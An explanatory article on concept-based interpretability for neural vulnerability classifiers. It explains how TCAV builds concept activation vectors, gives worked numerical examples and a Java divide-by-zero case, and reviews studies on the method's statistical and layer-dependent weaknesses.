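# Testing whether a concept in source code affects a neural vulnerability classifier's decisions

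## What is being tested, and what counts as a concept in code?

A vulnerability classifier is a neural network that takes a piece of source code, usually one function, and outputs a score for "vulnerable". Developers train it on functions labeled vulnerable or safe, then run it on new code to choose which functions a person should review first. Most research in the area treats the task as a yes-or-no question about a single function. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found this framing in 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed from leading software engineering and security venues.

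A reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 next to a function cannot tell from the score alone whether a missing safety check, the function's length, or its variable names raised it. One way to find out is to pick a property of the code in advance and test whether the classifier's output depends on it. Several such tests exist, and they support quite different conclusions.

### A weakness and a method that contains it

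Many datasets record the type of flaw with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses. A CWE number stands for a type of mistake and not for a particular bug in a particular product. MITRE's *CWE-369* is the entry for divide by zero. The following Java method has that weakness:

```java
static int share(Scanner in, int total) {
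    int parts = in.nextInt();
    return total / parts;
}
```

The `Scanner` reads a whole number from input, and the method divides by it. If the number is 0, Java throws an `ArithmeticException`, and unless other code handles the exception the program stops. According to SonarSource, a maker of code analysis tools, attackers can exploit this where the divisor comes from user input. The type of the number matters here. With `double` values the same division gives infinity or "not a number" and no exception, which is why the method uses `int`. The Java rule in CMU SEI's *Ensure that division and remainder operations do not result in divide-by-zero errors* likewise covers integers only, and requires a test of the divisor before the operation:

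```java
static int share(Scanner in, int total) {
    int parts = in.nextInt();
    if (parts == 0) {
        return 0;
    }
    return total / parts;
}
```

Artificial training data often follows the same pattern. In NIST's *Juliet Java 1.3 Test suite #111*, a collection of Java test cases sorted by CWE, the flawed code for CWE-369 divides by a value that may be zero. The safe code either checks for zero first or sets the divisor to a fixed nonzero number. Some cases in NIST's *Juliet Java 1.3 with extra support Test suite #109* are even more like `share` because they read the divisor from a network connection.

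### From code to score

The classifier first splits the code into small units of text called tokens. The line `return total / parts;` becomes `return`, `total`, `/`, `parts` and `;`, although many tokenisers split long names into several tokens. Classifiers usually accept a limited number of tokens. CodeBERT, a widely used neural network for code, takes only the first 510 tokens of a function, so a flaw after that point has no effect on the result.

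Each token then becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into new ones and passes them to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. There are often about a thousand for each token, and all of them together can be treated as a single point in a high-dimensional space. The last step turns the final activations into a logit, the network's raw score for a class, here "vulnerable". A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) converts a single logit *z* to a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. The tool raises an alarm when the probability passes a threshold its developers set.

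Some tests of a concept use the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations in a chosen layer. For each activation, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit changes when that activation rises slightly and the others stay fixed. If an entry is 0.4, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.004. The rate holds only close to the current values because the later layers are nonlinear. Gradient-based tests of concepts in code use small changes in the activations because the code itself can't be changed by such small amounts. A method either has a zero check or doesn't, and there is no token partway between `+` and `/`.

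### Three kinds of concept

A concept is a property of code that a person can name and check. *ConceptCoder* (Rahman, Tong and Le, 2026) treats concepts as more abstract than single tokens and less specific than the final verdict. In this sense, "contains the token `/`" is barely a concept, and "is vulnerable" is the verdict. A useful concept is also one that a program can label, because the tests need many examples with the concept and many without it.

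Concepts differ in how much of the code a reader has to understand to find them. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) sorts groups of similar activations into lexical, syntactic and semantic ones. The lexical groups included variable names ending in "1", the syntactic groups included the access modifiers `public`, `private` and `protected`, and one semantic group contained mathematical functions such as `abs` and `floor`. The same three categories work for properties of a whole method.

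A cast to integer is a lexical concept. In Java, writing `(int)` in front of an expression converts its value to a whole number. A text search for `(int)` finds nearly all of these casts, but it also matches `(int)` inside comments. A parser avoids that error because it identifies the grammatical role of each token. Sharma and colleagues took their syntactic labels from the parser Tree-sitter.

Cyclomatic complexity above 10 is a structural concept. The measure counts the independent paths through a function. Ferretti and Saletta (2022) tested both this concept and the cast on a Java vulnerability classifier in *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*. They gave each method one point, plus one for each conditional construct, `case` or `default` block, loop, and Boolean condition. The unchecked `share` scores 1. Adding the zero check raises the score to 2 or 3, depending on whether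 the condition inside the `if` earns its own point, but both scores are far below 10. Once the counting rule is fixed, a short program can compute the label exactly.

A divisor checked against zero is a semantic concept, and it is the hardest of the three to label. A search for `== 0` misses `0 == parts`, and it matches tests of the wrong variable and tests that come after the division. A correct label requires that every path to the division tests that divisor, and that its value does not change between the test and the division. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can trace this. According to MITRE, a static analysis tool models how data and control move through the program and looks for routes from a source of outside input to an operation that the input can harm. In `share`, the source is `in.nextInt()` and the operation is the division.

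Such labels contain mistakes. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against divide by zero, but says only that it finds "some instances" of the weakness. CMU SEI lists five tools with a checker for the rule, but enters "No" under "Detectable". Labeling statements by type takes less work, and Rahman and colleagues did this for seven concepts in C code. Their tool marks `if (p == NULL)` as a null check and `free(p)` as a memory release. A label of this kind shows that a check is present, but not that it guards the right operation.

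### Four claims about one concept

Suppose someone suspects that a classifier relies on casts to integer. The suspicion is easy to try out on `share`, because one can write `int parts = (int) in.nextInt();` in its second line. The value is an `int` already, so Java accepts the cast and the method behaves exactly as before. Four different statements could all pass for "the cast matters to the classifier":

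1. Association. In the dataset, methods with a cast carry the label "vulnerable" more often than methods without one.
2. Decodability. A linear probe can tell from the activations whether a method contains a cast. A linear probe is a linear classifier that someone trains on activations to predict whether the input has some property, and a concept is decodable if the probe also succeeds on inputs from outside its training set.
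3. Activation-level effect. The code of `share` stays as it is, someone shifts its activations in the direction that leads from methods without a cast to methods with one, and the output changes. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction of this kind.
4. Code-level effect. Someone writes the cast into `share`, leaves everything else alone, and the output changes.

A user who asks whether casts affect the verdict is asking about the code-level effect. None of the other three statements guarantees that effect, and a very small network can show why. One of its layers has two activations. Activation *a* is 1 if the method contains a cast and 0 if not. Activation *b* is 1 if the method divides without a zero check and 0 if it has the check. The logit is 4*b* − 2, so it does not depend on *a*.

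| Method | *a* | *b* | Logit | Probability of "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cast, zero check | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Cast, zero check | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| No cast, no zero check | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cast, no zero check | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

Now suppose that every available example with a cast lacks the zero check, and every example without a cast has it. The cast is then perfectly associated with the label. It is also decodable, because the two groups' activations are at (1, 1) and (0, 0), which a linear probe can separate.

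The direction from one group to the other is diagonal, so it raises *a* and *b* together. The checked version of `share` without a cast starts at (0, 0). Moving its activations the whole way along the diagonal raises the logit from −2 to 2 and flips the verdict, which is a large activation-level effect. Writing the cast into the code instead moves the method to (1, 0), where the logit is still −2 and the verdict doesn't change.

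The missing zero check is a confounder in this example, meaning a property that accompanies the concept in the data and itself affects the classifier's output. It became part of the diagonal because a cast and a missing check could not be told apart from the examples. Shifted activations have a further problem. No method in the table produces the point (0.5, 0.5), halfway along the diagonal, and a network's response to such a point may not resemble its response to any real code.

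The gap between decodability and influence also appears in real networks. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of the field, note that a network need not use the features that a probe uses, because the probe is trained separately. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, give an example from vulnerability detection. They compared vulnerable functions with their patched versions. Where the two versions had nearly the same length, linear probes gave the vulnerable one the higher score in 78% of pairs (the median over 67 language models). For six of those models, they also ranked the written verdicts in the same way over the full set of pairs. The verdicts were right in 50 to 57% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. The activations held information that the verdicts barely reflected.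 Cichoń and Dmitruk did not alter the activations along the probe's direction, which they say is the only way to show whether the models use that information.

### Why the reason behind a flag matters

Suppose a classifier responds to casts and ignores zero checks. It correctly flags the unchecked `share` when the method contains a cast. But it misses the same flaw in a project whose programmers read numbers without a cast, and it raises false alarms in one whose programmers cast everything and check everything. Measuring accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data won't reveal this problem, because the cast and the flaw still occur together there. *VISION* (2025), which presents a training method meant to reduce the problem, calls it spurious correlation, the usual name for a statistical link between a feature and a label that reflects no causal relation.

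The common datasets probably reward this behaviour. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurs in a function. On BigVul, one of the two most used datasets in their survey, it reached an F1 score of 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published system. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of flaws that the classifier finds, and its maximum is 1.) They also examined by hand 151 functions that really were vulnerable, and in every case a reader needed code outside the function to confirm the flaw. For example, one function divides by an argument, and its callers determine whether that argument can be zero. They showed that a system can score well from word counts alone, but did not prove that the best systems rely on them.

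*From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that trained classifiers do well mainly when the test data match the training data, and do substantially worse on datasets built independently by others. Reliance on irrelevant properties would produce this drop, but the drop is only weak evidence of reliance on any particular one, because independent datasets also differ in which projects they include and how they were labeled.

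Changing the code itself gives a more direct answer. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) took a vulnerable function from the operating system SerenityOS and inserted wordless comments containing as many tokens as the real fix had added. The comments left the flaw and the program's behaviour unchanged, but CodeBERT's probability of "vulnerable" rose past the alarm threshold, as it did with the real fix. Repairing `share` adds three lines, so a classifier of this kind may well rate the repaired method as more likely to be vulnerable than the broken one.

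## How does TCAV measure sensitivity to a concept?

Bian and colleagues could test the effect of comments on CodeBERT because comments are easy to insert, but other concepts are harder to isolate. For example, nobody can raise a method's cyclomatic complexity above 10 without changing other things about the method. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) instead measures a concept's effect through the network's activations. It derives a direction for the concept in one layer, then calculates whether a very small move in that direction would raise the logit of a chosen class.

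*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV for image classifiers. Its standard example is whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". The network doesn't need to be retrained, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes.

### From examples to a direction

Suppose again that someone suspects a vulnerability classifier of relying on casts to integer. The first half of the procedure has four steps:

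1. Collect a set of methods that contain the cast and a second set for comparison, usually of random methods.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record each method's activations at one layer as a point.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. It learns a list of weights *w* and an offset *b*, and predicts "cast" for activations *a* where *w* · *a* + *b* is above 0. The points where the sum is exactly 0 form a flat boundary.
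4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary that points to the cast side, and scale it to length 1. This vector is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

The weights *w* are at right angles to the boundary, so the CAV is *w* divided by its length. For example, weights of (3, 4) have length 5 and give the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

The examples alone define the concept, so if all the methods with a cast come from one project, the direction will also reflect that project's style. The comparison set matters as much. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative CAV, whose comparison set contains related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is striped textures. In code, one could compare casts to `int` with casts to `double`, which would remove from the direction whatever the two kinds of cast have in common.

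The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one case, while *Detecting Concepts*, Li's textbook chapter on the method, advises more than 50. With so few examples, it is worth checking that the linear classifier also succeeds on examples it was not trained on, as Kim and colleagues did at each layer of their networks. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, but accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers. This check shows only that the concept can be decoded from the network's activations, because no step so far has used its output.

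### The derivative and the count

The second half of the procedure brings in the output. For a single input *x*, the concept sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations that *x* produces at the chosen layer, and *v* is the CAV. The function *h* represents all the later layers, which take these activations and return the logit of the chosen class. The middle expression is the change in the logit per unit of movement along the CAV as the step size ε approaches zero. On the right, ∇*h* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations, and the dot means multiplying ∇*h* and *v* entry by entry and adding the products. Kim and colleagues write *S* with the subscripts *C*, *k* and *l* because its value depends on the concept, the class and the layer.

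The gradient points in the direction that increases the logit fastest. Li explains that the sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater.

The TCAV score then summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = |{*x* in *X* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

*X* is the set of inputs labeled with the class, and the vertical bars denote the size of a set. For "vulnerable", *X* contains the functions that the dataset labels vulnerable, whether or not the classifier flags them. The score is the share of those functions whose logit would rise. Without the gradient, one could only measure the share of functions on the concept side of the boundary, which is the kind of share Ferretti and Saletta used for their Java classifier.

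A layer with two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the logit be *h* = *a*₁*a*₂ and the CAV (0.6, 0.8). When *a*₁ rises, the product grows at the rate *a*₂, and the reverse also holds, so the gradient is (*a*₂, *a*₁). The sensitivity is therefore 0.6*a*₂ + 0.8*a*₁. Four inputs of the class give these values:

| Activations (*a*₁, *a*₂) | Logit | Gradient | Sensitivity | Counts as positive |
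|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | yes |
| (1, −2) | −2 | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | no |
| (3, −1) | −3 | (−1, 3) | 1.8 | yes |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | no |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. Their mean is 0.55.

### What the score leaves out

All four inputs are strongly sensitive to the concept, two in each direction, and their mean sensitivity is well above zero. The score is still 0.5, which usually counts as neutral. If the 1.8 became 18, the mean would rise to 4.6 and the score would not change. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and that one could use a measure that includes the size.

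*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative one. A concept with no effect on any input therefore gets a score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit for every input. In practice, the estimated sensitivities for a concept with no effect are rarely exactly zero but scatter around it, and tiny errors in the CAV determine their signs.

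Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steeply the vote rises around zero. With α = 1, the four sensitivities in the table contribute 0.99, 0.34, 0.96 and 0.08, and the score becomes 0.59. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near 0 moves every vote toward 0.5. In practice, they first divide each sensitivity by its uncertainty. The average then reflects how confident one can be that the sensitivities are positive, not how large they are.

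TCAV's sensitivity is also limited because it is a derivative, which is accurate only for very small steps. In the example, a step of length ε along the CAV changes the logit by *S*ε + 0.48ε². For the input (1, −2), the sensitivity is −0.4, but a step of length 1 raises the logit by 0.08. A step of that length raises three of the four logits, although only two of the sensitivities are positive. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) therefore take a step of fixed length and measure the change in the class probability directly. They compared both approaches on a network they had trained on tissue images in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast. The true effect for each image was the change in the prediction when they altered its contrast by 3%. The fixed-length step ranked the images closely to their true effects (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is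 perfect agreement), while TCAV's sensitivities had no detectable relation to the true effects (−0.09).

If the logit is a linear function of the activations, the gradient is the same for every input. Every input then has the same sensitivity to the concept, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. For example, the two-activation network in the previous section had the logit 4*b* − 2. Its gradient is (0, 4) and the CAV for the cast is the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), so every method has a sensitivity of 2.8. The cast therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, even though adding a cast to the code does not change the network's output. Pfau and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect in real networks, where scores moved further from neutral at layers closer to the output, which have less nonlinear computation after them.

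### Is the score better than chance?

Any two sets of examples, even random ones, produce a CAV and therefore a score. In one network that Kim and colleagues examined, the concept "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" at one layer. They needed a way to reject such results.

Kim and colleagues keep the concept examples fixed and repeat the procedure with different random examples, typically 500 times, because the CAV varies with the random examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyses this variation in detail. Kim and colleagues then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean of the scores differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when testing several hypotheses. The "dotted" result did not pass this test.

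Common practice instead compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are built with a random set of examples in place of the concept set. Li recommends at least 10 random sets. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) builds its random CAVs from pairs of random sets and requires a *p*-value below 0.01. It reports that random CAVs often score very close to 0.5 on average, in which case the two versions of the test are nearly the same. But random directions sometimes average 0.7, as they did for two of the abuse classifiers described below. A meaningless direction could then appear significant if its scores were compared with a fixed value of 0.5.

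Many repetitions also make small differences statistically significant. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of about 0.0045. A mean of 0.52 is then more than four standard errors from 0.5, even though the concept raises the logit for just over half of the inputs.

Pfau and colleagues doubt that the t-test filters out much. They paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated, colour with "apron" and texture with "great white shark", and ran TCAV on GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier. With the t-test, each concept was significant at every layer they tried. Their alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the examples, trains a vector on the shuffled data, and repeats this up to 500 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from neutral as the real vector's. With this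 test and their finite step, the false-positive rate fell to 5% for colour and 13% for texture, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests. When they used the permutation test with TCAV's own sensitivities instead of the finite step, 60% of the texture results remained significant. Some of these results may not be false positives, because Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs by intuition and could not know that the network ignores colour in aprons.

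### Networks with a known answer

Checking whether TCAV scores are right requires a network whose reliance on a concept is known from another source. Kim and colleagues trained four such networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. Each network's training data had a different noise level. In one version, the caption always named the right class. At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance that its correct caption would be replaced with a random word such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption, or both.

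Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. This accuracy should be high if the network uses the picture and low if it depends on the caption. For TCAV, they made one CAV from pictures of each class and another from captions, with all other pixels shuffled. The two measures agreed. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the picture concept's TCAV score were both high at all noise levels. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

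Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the same task using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how important the picture and the caption were to two of the four networks, one with no noise and one with 100% noise. They saw two kinds of map. The workers correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

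The experiment supports TCAV, but it covers only four networks and its check is approximate. A network that is accurate on images without captions can classify them from the picture alone, but it might still rely on the caption when there is one. A caption is also far easier to separate from a picture of a cucumber than a cast is from the rest of a Java method.

A harder test gave a more mixed result. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 image classifiers, each to detect one of four features of skin lesions. They paired the training images so that the two in each pair differed in the target feature but hardly at all in the six other features they tracked. TCAV passed if the target had the highest score, and that score was significant, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the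 16 classifiers and failed for all four that were transformers, the type of network to which CodeBERT belongs. A method that used an image generator to change the images themselves identified the target in all 16. The researchers also tested some of the classifiers with the version of TCAV in the software library Captum, using its default settings. In those tests, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1, which leaves little basis for ranking one concept above another.

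### From images to code

TCAV takes its derivative at a hidden layer, so its formulas apply to code unchanged even though tokens are discrete. According to its PyPI page, the official software package includes an example for models trained on discrete data. Wenkmann and Garreau computed CAVs for two language models, including a film review classifier, and defined their concepts by sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. Still, Li describes the use of TCAV on text as relatively limited.

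TCAV expects one list of numbers per input, but a transformer layer produces one list per token, so we have to decide how to combine them. For image networks, where activations form a grid, Kim and colleagues flatten the layer by joining all its numbers into one long list. For CodeBERT, with up to 512 positions and 768 numbers at each, this list would have 393,216 entries. A linear classifier can separate a few hundred examples in such a large space almost regardless of how they are labeled, so its accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that it has learned the concept. Flattening also ties the concept to a position. A cast at the tenth token and a cast at the two-hundredth affect different parts of the list, so a direction learned from one may not detect the other.

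The alternative is pooling, which combines the lists of all tokens into one, for example by averaging them. This removes the dependence on position and keeps the list at 768 entries. But a cast occupies only a few tokens, so it may contribute little to the average in a long method. The derivative is also harder to define, because the later layers take the separate lists as input, not their average. One solution is to add the same small step ε*v* to every token's list, which moves the average by ε*v*. The sensitivity is then the sum, over all tokens, of the dot product of each token's gradient with the CAV.

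Many transformer classifiers avoid both problems at their last layer. They add a special marker to the start of the text and classify the text using only the marker's last-layer activations, which combine information from the whole text. A CAV computed from these activations has a manageable length, and the derivative needs no extra definition.

### A text transformer as a worked case

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) used this last option in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*. They studied three public classifiers of abusive language, built on the transformer RoBERTa and named after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. They were concerned that a classifier may treat a relevant concept as sufficient for a label, as if the label applied whenever the concept is present. Negative emotion often goes with abuse, but a sentence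 such as "they are oppressed" expresses it without being abusive. Similarly, division in code is relevant to divide-by-zero errors, but most divisions are harmless.

The main concept was describing a protected group in negative emotional terms. They generated examples from the template "[group] are [word]", using seven groups and several hundred words for disgust and anger. They computed each CAV from 50 of these sentences and 200 random tweets. They then measured the sensitivity of the "abusive" logit to the concept on 2,000 ordinary tweets, where Kim and colleagues would have used texts labeled abusive. The score therefore shows whether the concept would push everyday text towards "abusive". The equivalent test for a vulnerability classifier would use safe functions to see whether a concept could cause false alarms.

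They call the usual TCAV score the direction score, and they also introduced a magnitude score, which is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the total number of inputs. For the four inputs in the table above, the magnitude score is (2.2 + 1.8) / 4 = 1.0.

To check both scores, they took 140 hateful and 140 harmless sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences. Both groups contain the concept, including harmless sentences such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." They measured accuracy at every possible threshold for flagging a sentence and subtracted the average from 1 to get a false sufficiency value. This value is 0 for a classifier that separates the two groups at every threshold, and 0.5 for one that gives every sentence the same label and is therefore right half the time.

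| Classifier | Direction score (random concepts) | Magnitude score (random concepts) | False sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) | 0.50 |

TweetEval did no better on these sentences than a classifier that always gives the same verdict. It was also the only classifier for which both scores differed significantly from those of random concepts. Only the direction score differed significantly for Jigsaw, and only the magnitude score did for Civil Comments. The ordinary TCAV score could not have singled out TweetEval, since it reached 1 for both TweetEval and Jigsaw. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that, when no suitable test sentences exist, the magnitude score can help identify a classifier that relies too heavily on a concept.

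They repeated the study with unprotected groups, such as teachers and football players, and with four emotions. TweetEval again had the highest magnitude score and the highest false sufficiency for every emotion. However, Civil Comments had a higher false sufficiency than Jigsaw for all four emotions but a lower magnitude score. For anger, Civil Comments and TweetEval had almost the same false sufficiency (0.35 and 0.36) but very different magnitude scores (0.02 and 0.17). The magnitude score was therefore useful for finding the worst of the three classifiers, but not reliable for ranking them.

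The scale of the logits may explain part of the disagreement. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 2 while leaving its threshold at a logit of 0 doubles the magnitude score but changes no verdicts. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend using their scores only to compare classifiers, not as absolute values. Even that comparison is safer after dividing each classifier's sensitivities by the typical spread of its logits.

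## When can a TCAV score be trusted?

Suppose a vulnerability classifier gets a TCAV score of 0.9 for casts to integer, and the score passes its significance test. If every step was sound, then for 90% of the functions labeled vulnerable, moving one layer's activations very slightly along the CAV would raise the "vulnerable" logit. It does not follow that a cast raises the logit, because a real cast moves the activations a finite distance, and not necessarily in the direction of the CAV.

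### Slope and finite change

Suppose a method's logit is *h*(*t*) = *t* − *t*², where *t* is the distance its activations have moved along the CAV. The slope, 1 − 2*t*, is 1 at *t* = 0, so TCAV counts the method as positively sensitive. But the logit rises only until *t* = 0.5, then falls to 0 at *t* = 1 and −2 at *t* = 2. If adding a cast to the method moves its activations from *t* = 0 to *t* = 2, the cast lowers the logit despite the positive sensitivity.

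The score for a whole class then depends on how many functions already have the cast. Suppose 70% of the vulnerable functions have no cast and are at *t* = 0, while the other 30% have one and are at *t* = 2, where the slope is −3. Adding a cast would lower the logit of every function that lacks one, but the TCAV score is 0.7, which looks like moderate evidence that casts raise the logit.

A slope can also miss an effect. Many networks contain units that output 0 for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the input is −1, the slope is 0, but adding 3 to the input raises the output from 0 to 2.

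The remedy is to also compute the change in the logit for finite steps, as Pfau and colleagues did. A natural step length is the average distance along the CAV between methods with the concept and methods without it. Long steps may produce activations that no real code produces, so *Explaining Explainability* typically kept its steps to 1% of the average length of the layer's activation vectors. Trying several lengths shows whether the effect keeps its sign beyond the smallest steps.

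### When only a linear map follows the layer

If the logit is a linear function of the layer's activations, the TCAV score for any one CAV can only be 0 or 1. The gradient is then the same list of weights *u* for every input, so the concept sensitivity is always *u* · *v*, where *v* is the CAV. The score depends only on the sign of *u* · *v*, so even a weak effect can give a score of 1.

For example, suppose *u* · *v* is 0.001 and methods with a cast are 2 units further along the CAV than methods without one. Moving a method's activations 2 units along the CAV raises its logit by 0.002. If the logits have a standard deviation of 2, this is a thousandth of a standard deviation, but the TCAV score is 1. With a slightly different CAV, *u* · *v* could be −0.001 and the score would be 0.

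Averaging over repeated CAVs hides the problem. A mean score of 0.7 from ten CAVs would mean that seven scored 1 and three scored 0, not that 70% of the functions are sensitive to casts. Using the probability instead of the logit doesn't help, because the probability always rises and falls with the logit.

This problem affects the most convenient activations to test in a transformer classifier, those of the start-of-text marker in the last layer. Some classifiers apply a nonlinear step before turning these activations into a logit, but others use only a single linear map, and for those TCAV needs an earlier layer. *Explaining Explainability* leaves out the last convolutional layer of both its networks for this reason.

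At any layer, the size of the sensitivities is worth reporting along with their signs. One readable measure is the mean sensitivity times the typical distance between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the logits. In the example, this is 0.001 × 2 / 2 = 0.001. Because this estimate is based on slopes, it still needs the check with finite steps.

### Variation between random samples

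Testing the same concept at the same layer can give different scores when the random examples used for comparison differ. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run may give 0.7 and another 0.5. They studied this variation with images, tables, text, and images combined with text. For each sample size *N* from 10 to 300, they computed 50 CAVs, each with a new draw of *N* random examples, and repeated the experiment 10 times. They measured the CAVs' variability by adding the variances of their entries.

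The variability fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, as their theory predicts, so doubling the number of random examples about halves it. The TCAV scores behaved differently. In most settings, their variance stayed about the same as the CAVs became more stable. The following values come from the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted for one layer of a film review classifier built on BERT, a transformer closely related to CodeBERT:

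| Random examples per CAV | Variability of the CAV | Standard deviation of the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

When the number of examples increases from 10 to 300, the CAV's variability falls by almost four fifths, but the standard deviation of the score falls by only about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero. If an input's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimate is positive about half the time, no matter how precise the CAV is. All inputs also share the same CAV, so many of these estimates can change sign together. Averaging over more functions of the class therefore doesn't remove the error.

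Wenkmann and Garreau's advice depends on the purpose. For a stable direction, for example to shift activations along it, they recommend using as many random examples per CAV as possible and taking the difference between the two groups' mean activations. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so ten runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.15 to about 0.05. They don't recommend one sample size for all cases, because the numbers change with the network, the layer and the software.

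Schnoor and colleagues object that dividing a fixed number of examples among several runs makes each CAV noisier. Assuming normal distributions, they derive a setting in which the gradual vote of their α-TCAV lets one CAV trained on all the examples match the mean of the repeated runs with no larger variance. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because the ordinary yes-or-no vote still needs repeated runs and a single CAV is an option only with the gradual vote.

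Repeated runs usually use the same concept examples, so they don't show how much the score depends on which examples were chosen. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which reviews earlier work on concept tests, reports that small changes to the concept examples can shift the scores substantially. Drawing a new subset of the examples for each run would include this variation in the result.

### Layers that disagree

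In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues trained small image classifiers on Elements, an artificial dataset of colored and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers could identify shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both layers, so accuracy was no basis for preferring either result. In the image classifier ResNet-50, stripes appeared to raise the logits for tigers and leopards when tested at a late layer, but not at earlier layers.

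To find out how common this is, they checked whether each layer's TCAV score was above or below the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 over 690 concept-class pairs in Elements and 0.87 over 96 pairs in ResNet-50, so most layers agreed. But it was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50. They used eight layers in ResNet-50, so a score of 0.5 there means that six layers were on one side and two on the other.

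A single layer can also make every concept look important. *GCAV* (2025), which presents a method for combining CAVs across layers, reports that all the tested concepts had high scores for "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet.

Some disagreement is to be expected because the computation between two layers is nonlinear, so the same step at the earlier layer leads to different steps at the later layer, depending on the input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two fixed vectors, one at each layer, can match for every input only if this computation is linear, except for a possible extra term that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier layer's vector. They consider this unlikely in a real network, and suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

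One recommendation is to compute CAVs at several layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) measures how well two layers agree as 1 minus the difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over all concepts. For a concept with scores of 0.45 and 0.55, the agreement is 0.9, although the scores are on opposite sides of neutral. A report should therefore give each layer's score and random baseline. If the scores indicate opposite effects at different layers, they don't support a general statement about the network.

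### One CAV, several concepts

A CAV can represent more than the concept it is named after, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They compared networks trained on different versions of Elements. In one version, shape and color were independent, and in another, only triangles could be red. They tested the class "striped triangles", for which color is irrelevant. In the second network, "red" had a high TCAV score, as did "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not rely on red. The CAV for red also partly represented triangles.

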